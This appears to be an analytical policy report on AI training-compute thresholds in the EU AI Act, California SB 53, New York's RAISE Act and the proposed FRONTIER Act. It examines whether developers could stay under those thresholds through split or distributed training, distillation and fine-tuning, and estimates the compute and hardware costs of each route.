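# Avoiding AI compute thresholds through split training runs, distillation and fine-tuning of existing models

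## How a training-compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. If training an AI model takes more than that amount, its developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator, registering, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Below the threshold, the developer has fewer duties or none. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York chose 10²⁶, ten times as much. These figures refer to the total number of operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled.

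A developer might reach a dangerous capability while staying under a compute threshold in three ways. A split training run divides work that would cross the threshold as a whole among several sites, stages or companies, so that each part has a smaller compute count of its own. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, so that the student acquires abilities that someone else paid to develop. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Anyone can do this once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

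### Why lawmakers count operations

The main reason for using compute as the measure is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which training a model with more compute lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss usually comes with wider abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, base their case for compute on this correlation, and add that people use and rely on capable models more, so a failure can do more harm. The correlation is loose, however. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, and that some trained with little could be quite dangerous.

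Timing matters almost as much. A developer has to know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, if only to arrange for the chips, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists. Capabilities can't be tested until the model has been trained, and nobody knows how many users it will have until it is on the market. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute. They want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer evaluation, and to base the choice of safety measures mostly on the results of that evaluation.

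Training compute also correlates with cost. Pistillo and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialised hardware, so a high threshold does not cover universities and small companies. Outsiders can also check a developer's compute use to some extent, because companies that rent out computing power know how much each customer used.

The most important claim for avoidance is that a threshold of this kind is hard to get around, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally ends up with a weaker model, which is less of a worry. Heim and Koessler say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". It also assumes that a single developer trains a single model from scratch, and none of the three routes fits that assumption. Splitting a run doesn't change the total compute, only whose count it appears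 in. Distillation and fine-tuning both rely on compute that another developer has already used. The argument is sound for the case it describes, but it doesn't establish how much capability a developer would have to give up on each of the three routes.

### Estimating the compute of a run

For most language models a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are for processing the token, when the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four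 more operations.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under two thirds of the EU's main threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with downloadable weights, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well short of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of that size.

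The other way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 10,000 A100s running for a year, and more in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at full speed.

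For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model well over the EU threshold. The formula also covers only the main training run, and laws have different rules on adding compute from later stages or from an earlier developer's work.

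Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't think this matters much because the compute used for leading models has been growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for models far from the threshold, but for a developer who expects to use 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the choice of method could determine whether the law applies.

### The triggers in December 2026

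The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The AI Act itself sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and a model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set the other at 10²³, as a rough test of whether a model that can generate language, images or video is "general-purpose".

In the United States, the compute threshold is consistently 10²⁶ operations. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this threshold, and that both apply their heavier duties based on the same revenue test of $500 million a year, including affiliates.

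| Trigger | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (Commission guidelines) | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates |
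| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days; a public safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026; no registration |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration portal open |
| FRONTIER Act (US, federal) | 10²⁶ | Registration, safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, depending on the developer's size | Bill in House committees; sponsor is redrafting it |

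New York launched its filing portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Morrison Foerster's list of what the disclosure statement must contain includes the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but not its training compute. The developer must file again every two years. Each developer calculates its own training compute and files nothing if the total is below 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which is sensible, but the memorandum stays in the company's own files. A large developer that fails to file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. The state attorney general can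 also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts a missing disclosure statement as a violation.

The federal bill has hardly advanced through Congress, although the politics around it have changed. LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, was hoping in September for a November hearing. On 19 November, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, instead published an outline of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive. The full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) came out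 ten days later. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She will probably have to introduce the bill again, because any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has a drafting error that still needs correcting. It prints the threshold as 10 × 26, which is literally 260 operations, though readers take it to mean 10²⁶.

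The 10²⁶ threshold entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report models above the threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. States have since enacted laws that use the same figure.

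### Evasion, avoidance and non-coverage

Tax lawyers distinguish evasion from avoidance, and the two terms describe two of the reasons a model can end up outside these laws. Evasion is breaking the rule and hiding it. A developer evades if it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has enough revenue to be required to file, and tells New York that it has nothing to file. Avoidance is lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the rule never applies, for instance by stopping a run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the duties begin at 10²⁶. Compute structuring, the splitting or altering of training work to stay below a threshold, can be either, depending on whether the law adds the pieces together. If it does, a developer that reports them separately has broken the law.

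The third case, and probably the most common, is non-coverage, where the developer stays below the threshold without intending to avoid regulation. For example, a company might train a 70-billion-parameter model like the one above because its customers can't afford to run anything bigger. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of the AI Act.

Avoidance and non-coverage can look identical. Two developers may each stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, one to escape the paperwork and the other because it ran out of money, and their models may be equally dangerous. The distinction matters to lawmakers because each case calls for a different remedy. Evasion calls for detection and penalties, while avoidance calls for an anti-circumvention clause, which applies the rule to arrangements made to escape it. Such a clause doesn't cover a developer who wasn't trying to escape the rule. If that developer's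 model worries the public, lawmakers have to change the threshold or use a different test.

### Algorithmic progress

As training methods improve, more models of a given capability fall below a fixed compute threshold, even if no developer is trying to avoid it. Better architectures, data and training recipes reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this trend. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

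Under the central estimate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP one year takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. The compute needed falls below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after a little more than two years. It would do so after about 17 months at the fast end of the interval and nearly four years at the slow end.

Even that range may understate the uncertainty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced most of the gains over the same years to improvements that help mainly at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests, and no single rate describes models of every size. Both papers also cover only the years up to 2023, before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts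 tasks and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. Roughly threefold a year is a reasonable working estimate for 2026, but it is an extrapolation.

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Cheaper training is a reason to lower it. But cheaper training also brings smaller companies over the existing threshold, and experience may show that models at that level are fairly harmless, which are both reasons to raise it. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the official in charge would review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking efficiency gains into account, and could raise it, but lowering it would take a new act of Congress.

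## Four views on how much the gaps matter

Hardly anyone claims that training compute measures danger well. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call it "only a very crude proxy for risk", citing Sara Hooker, a leading critic of thresholds. Writers disagree about whether a crude measure is good enough and what lawmakers should do if developers can get around it. Some expect thresholds to stop working. Others would keep them up to date, back them with rules on hardware, or replace them with rules for large AI companies.

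### Capability without one large training run

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is an early statement of the pessimistic view. The American policy writer Dean Ball published it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year because compute keeps getting cheaper, but if lawmakers raise it to spare startups, they miss more of the smaller models that have caught up through better methods. His example is the original GPT-4, which far smaller models matched on key benchmarks within about eighteen months of its release.

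Hyperdimensional's earlier post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, adds that a threshold itself gives developers a reason to use less compute. The threshold probably adds little incentive, since using less compute already saves developers a lot of money on chips.

The release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 strengthened Ball's case. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it gives better answers when it has more time to reason. A training threshold doesn't count inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Ball thought that SB 1047, a bill aimed at the next generation of leading models, would probably have missed both o1-preview and o1-mini. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that training thresholds could lose much of their value if developers mainly use the extra inference compute to serve users, but that the effects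 are harder to predict if developers use it inside the laboratory, as part of a more complicated training process.

According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), governments had an unusually easy time when developers improved models mainly through ever larger initial training runs. Such runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can track, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what each run would produce. If developers stopped relying on such runs, regulators would lose these advantages as well as a convenient threshold.

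Ball's other argument is about training across several data centres, which he calls decentralized training and most researchers call distributed training. He imagines a know-your-customer rule that requires data centres to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could split the work among a few sites and stay below the limit at each one. This is a gap in monitoring more than in the threshold itself, because the run uses the same total compute and the developer still has the duties that apply to that total.

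He was cautious about how far this would go, because nobody knew in 2024 whether a developer could divide a large run among data centres with different owners, over long distances or across different kinds of chip. He still expected progress because so many people wanted the technique to work. Large companies struggle to get enough electricity in one place, universities and startups would like to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have to work around export controls. One of his doubts has since been resolved by research, cited in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that mixed types of chip in a single run without making the model worse.

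In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) challenges the link between compute and risk. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that better data, better training methods and new architectures can make up for less compute. She also thinks researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. If so, nobody can show that 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is the right threshold, and she finds no justification for either figure in the policies that use them.

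One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because developers often train small models on far more data, so the gap in compute can be much narrower than the gap in size.

Her list of things that escape the count is more damaging, and it includes all three routes around a threshold. The count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Companies publish models between stages of training and others train them further, so nobody has a reliable total. When many participants contribute hardware to a run, tracing the compute may not be feasible. Developers can also train several specialist models separately and merge them, and the rules Hooker examined didn't specify whether to add up the separate runs. President Biden's executive order had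 a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

Hooker overstates the point about distillation in the EU's case. Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the AI Act that lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts toward the threshold.

She would keep thresholds but replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and she would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. As the leading models improved, the threshold would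 rise, and a distilled copy of last year's best model could fall outside the law without becoming any less capable.

If Ball and Hooker are right, dangerous capabilities will appear more and more often in models below the thresholds, even if every developer reports honestly.

### A first filter that lawmakers can maintain

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but think it is misdirected. They want compute used only as a first filter, so they think crossing a threshold should mostly trigger duties that are fairly light and easy to remove, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. They argue that Hooker overlooks this function and describes the existing laws inaccurately.

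Regulators in other fields work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a thorough risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and no prior finding of harm is needed.

They consider a compute threshold harder to game than the obvious alternatives, because cutting compute usually cuts capability too. With a capability test, a developer can train a model to do badly while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms, has no agreed method of measurement, and developers could game it in the same way if it were defined by test scores.

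Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run. They say that the scaling laws describe that stage, that later training used little compute in comparison, and that developers repeat later training so often that counting it each time would be a burden. They would allow for later improvements by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. They don't expect such improvements to let a model overtake one whose pre-training used orders of magnitude more compute.

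This part of their case has held up least well because it relied on how developers worked in 2024, before reinforcement learning took up a larger share of training. It also excludes fine-tuning compute from the count by design.

A better reply to the critics is that a filter only has to catch dangerous capabilities when they first appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently had the most training compute, so new dangers will probably show up there first. Pistillo and colleagues add that responsible developers at the frontier can give everyone else time to work out safety practices and defences before the capabilities spread. A distilled model or a modified open-weight model follows a stronger or earlier one, which the regulator may already know about. This is a good argument for thresholds as an early warning,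 but they are weaker as a means of control because the company that builds the later model may have no duties.

Pistillo and colleagues are open about the risk of avoidance. They expect that some companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and that data centres could move to countries with looser rules. They report several proposed remedies:

- monitoring compute use below the threshold, to spot developers who split or outsource their training
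- adding other criteria, such as test results, cost or energy use
- setting a lower threshold for open-weight models, since other people can train them further and nobody can recall them
- letting regulators change the threshold quickly, if necessary before public consultation

All this depends on someone updating the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Commission has not yet changed its main threshold.

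Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they represent one school of thought more than two independent judgements. His position seems stable. Pistillo and colleagues still presented thresholds as possibly the most effective option available when they updated their paper after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler say compute could become a poor guide to risk, but they expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

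### Rules for models need rules for hardware

A threshold for models can only work if the regulator finds out about the training run. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says one advantage of compute is that lawmakers can align rules for models with rules for computing infrastructure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe, thinks rules for models will fail without rules for hardware.

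Rahman, who works at MIRI, argues that governments can find frontier training today because it takes place in enormous data centres, which they can spot from their size and power use. Newer training methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others, so the sites no longer need extremely fast connections. Rahman concludes that a developer could train a large model on many small clusters of chips, each below the size at which its owner has to register it, and evade the rules by not reporting the model as required.

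Rahman considers a rich and determined developer, often one defying a strict international treaty. He accepts that the extra cost makes spreading hardware across many sites unattractive at present, but thinks developers may pay it if regulation starts to hold them back. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much less strict than such a treaty. They mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and few companies would spread their hardware across a continent to avoid that. Rahman's argument becomes much more important if governments move from requiring disclosure to banning training runs.

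MIRI has changed its own proposal because of this work. Its draft treaty required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip. The rule also covered chips that work together over a network, so the draft already banned splitting a run among unregistered sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this ban was hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, on the memory attached to the chips. Memory restricts how large a model a site can hold, and a limit on speed alone allows slower chips with a lot of memory.

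A milder proposal would require record-keeping and reporting of large customers by cloud providers, who already know how much compute each customer uses. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer duties for cloud companies with foreign clients, but the revocation of Biden's order left the rule's future uncertain.

Developers could still get around such records through compute structuring, which means splitting a training run among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. Each company would see only a modest job, so someone would have to combine their records to see the full run.

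Who owns the hardware also matters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread over several clusters from training that a community carries out on contributed hardware. A regulator can usually look for one responsible company in the first case, but there may not be one in the second.

Critics of this approach doubt that governments can control hardware well enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument is persuasive against monitoring every computer, but registering large groups of specialised chips is a much smaller task. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* observes that the biggest data centres are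 still easy to track.

### The developer as the trigger

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law should apply to a company once it spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute, instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous enough to regulate. They accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but think a model's training compute is a bad one and will get worse.

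Part of their argument is that nobody will be able to define training compute for long. They list questions that a law would have to settle:

- Does it include the compute that generated synthetic training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training?
- If a covered model helps to discover a more efficient design, does the law also cover a small new model that uses the design?

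Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer these questions, but there are many possible answers. States could choose different ones, so a model might be covered by the law in one state but not in another. Companies would have reason to exploit the definitions to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training practices, at considerable expense and with little gain in safety.

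They also argue that some of the risk comes from a company's activities, whichever model is involved. For example, an employee might sabotage a critical safety system, or the company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm. American law has long regulated finance and insurance at the company level, and products change quickly in those industries too. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so a law could cover them all without affecting much of the rest of the industry. For now, its main purpose would be to help the public and the government understand the risks.

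A company can't avoid a threshold on its yearly spending by dividing a training run into stages or spreading it over several sites. If its spending exceeds the threshold, the law can also cover its distilled and fine-tuned models. But a small company that builds on somebody else's model may spend too little to be covered. California and New York have partly adopted this approach with revenue tests, which apply only in addition to a compute threshold.

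Ball's position on regulation has changed. In 2024 he wrote that policymakers should assume they do not control AI, and warned that trying to control it would drive development into secrecy. In 2025 he and Ramakrishnan drafted sample statutory language for regulating frontier developers, although they did not endorse any particular set of duties. His opinion of compute thresholds hardly changed. Even in 2024 he thought they were acceptable as a temporary way to identify the models of the four largest companies, and a trigger based on the developer identifies those companies directly.

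### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which are open to evidence.

- What does it cost to split a training run? If it is cheap, a threshold for models needs hardware rules behind it, as MIRI argues. If it is expensive, only developers facing severe restrictions are likely to try.
- How much capability does distillation transfer, and for how much compute? The claim that cutting compute cuts capability fails to the extent that a cheaply trained student comes close to its teacher.
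- What can a developer add to an open-weight model? Heim and Koessler expect later training to leave models in roughly the same order of capability. Hooker thinks it can change a model's risk dramatically.
- What can legal wording reach? Pistillo and colleagues think careful drafting can deal with some of the creative accounting, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the technology to keep outrunning the definitions.
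- What can a regulator see? A rule that adds up divided training is of little use if nobody can connect the parts.
- Would another trigger do better? Spending is a poor guide to what a small company can build on someone else's model. Capability tests are closer to the risk, but they come after training has begun, and developers can game them.

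## What it costs to divide a training run

The cost of dividing a training run depends on the method. A company can train a model in successive stages at almost no extra cost. It can also train one model at several sites at once, but this wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Separate organisations can cheaply train parts of a model and combine them afterwards, although researchers have mostly tried this with small models.

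### Successive stages

A training run is easy to stop and restart because developers regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint and can resume from it an hour or a year later. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that large runs often stop anyway. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty chips or memory.

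Developers also change the training data from one stage to the next. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence for an open-weight model that Covenant AI released in March 2026. Its developers trained it on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data, and finally on 15 billion tokens of conversations and instructions. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the web text stage took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and each later stage took a little over 1% of that.

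No technical barrier prevents a developer from splitting the large first stage too. Two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP produce nearly the same model as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, at nearly the same cost. If the law counts each stage separately instead of adding them together, a developer can therefore avoid the threshold at almost no extra cost.

### One model at several sites

Large models already train on thousands of chips at once, usually through data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data. After every step, the groups exchange their parameter updates so that all the copies stay identical, which requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that if someone trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections, each exchange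 would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training gets around this by exchanging changes much less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps on its own data. The sites then average their changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start again from the result:

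θ_new = θ_old − α × average(θ_old − θ_site)

Here θ_old stands for the parameters all the sites started from, θ_site for one site's parameters after its local steps, and α for how far to move the shared model. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The original version also uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight sites training this way did as well as sites that exchanged changes at every step, with 500 times less communication. Later experiments at larger scale were less favorable. Epoch AI reads the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) as showing that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same proportional effect,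 a run at 10,000 sites needs about six times as many operations as a run at one site, though Epoch AI admits that this is a naive extrapolation.

Most of the wasted compute comes from averaging the copies of the model. Rahman compares training to walking downhill towards a lower loss. If two copies walk down neighbouring valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. In his simulations, this effect leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute useful, depending mainly on the size of the model and the number of copies. Waiting longer between exchanges wastes only about 2–10%, and compressing the changes before sending them wastes about 1%.

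A split training run needs more operations than a single run to produce an equally good model. The legal threshold is measured in operations, so this is a problem for a developer who hopes to stay under it by splitting a run.

Large companies have other reasons to spread their training out. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. Google's researchers also want runs that continue when hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which sites no longer wait for each other,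 and reports results comparable to ordinary data-parallel training at several scales.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy, sending back only their attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, for which the startup Prime Intellect used a decentralised network to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Estimates of the cost of splitting mostly concern pre-training, so they will overstate the difficulty if developers put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning.

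### Public demonstrations so far

Covenant-72B is the largest public demonstration of low-communication training with a known compute total. Anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet, and at least 70 participants contributed, with an average of about 17 at a time. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, which they had compressed more than 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues calculate that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This figure does not account for the compute that averaging wastes.

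The model performs respectably for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data could have offset a loss in performance from the distributed training. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

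Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly five times the European Commission's guideline of 10²³ for general-purpose models and about half of the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban pre-training. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is about 21 times Covenant-72B's compute, and the American threshold is about 210 times.

A newer and much smaller run, Pluralis-8B, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Avraham and colleagues divided the model as well as the data, so each of the 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, held only one section of the model. They report 63% of the efficiency of a data-centre run for the same pooled compute, although machines joined and left throughout the 40 days. No participant ever held the complete model, which makes it hard to say which of them a law should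 treat as the developer.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's record, saying in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. The parameter count alone can't settle the dispute, because compute depends just as much on the number of tokens. The company also announced that it was retraining the model in public so that others could verify it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan by the network that hosted Covenant-72B to train an even larger model. The plan doesn't seem to have produced a finished model yet.

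The growth rate of these projects is a better reason to take them seriously than any one model. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If compute kept growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, a public run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. That seems too fast, because Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from about fifteen months earlier.

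Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop the growth of decentralised training, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's home computers. A network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to cross the EU threshold but well short of the American one. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, like Bitcoin's, could far exceed both thresholds. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

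### The cost of passing each threshold

In a study for MIRI, Rahman considers a rich developer that, acting alone, splits a training run across sites too small to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million to pass 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶. The 10²⁵ figure is about three times the cost of doing the work in one place.

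These numbers refer to compute, and the resulting models would be weaker than the compute suggests. The numbers therefore make the EU threshold look easier to avoid than it is.

The study estimates a model's quality by making two deductions from the number of operations that the hardware performs. The first is for what the developer loses by splitting the run, and the three thresholds refer to the compute that remains after it. The second is for the limited memory of small sites, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than it would choose in a data centre. The developer can then use up its compute only by training the model on a huge amount of data, and additional data helps less and less. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, a given amount of compute produces the lowest loss when the developer balances the size of the model against the amount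 of data. The result after both deductions is the compute that an efficient single-site run would need to produce an equally good model.

| Hardware cost | Operations performed (calculated from the study's efficiency factors) | After losses from splitting | After adjusting for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
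| $441 million | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The $1.6 million model remains above 10²⁴ FLOP, but no law in force uses that figure. The $31 million model is only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A developer could openly train an equally good model in one data centre without crossing the threshold.

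The cheapest model Rahman lists that is worth more than 10²⁵ FLOP costs the developer about $441 million. The $3.8 billion model is worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶, which none of the listed cases reaches. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 from 2023 used roughly the same amount of compute, although a developer using today's methods would get a better model from it.

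Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models that exceed every existing or proposed threshold and are "as capable as current frontier models". His numbers support the claim about thresholds if it refers to compute, but not the claim about capability, at least by his own measure of quality.

The wasted operations still count towards a threshold. The $441 million run performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a developer who reported it honestly would exceed both the American and EU thresholds, with a model equivalent to one from an undivided run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Splitting only helps a developer who conceals the total, or whose operations are not added together under the law.

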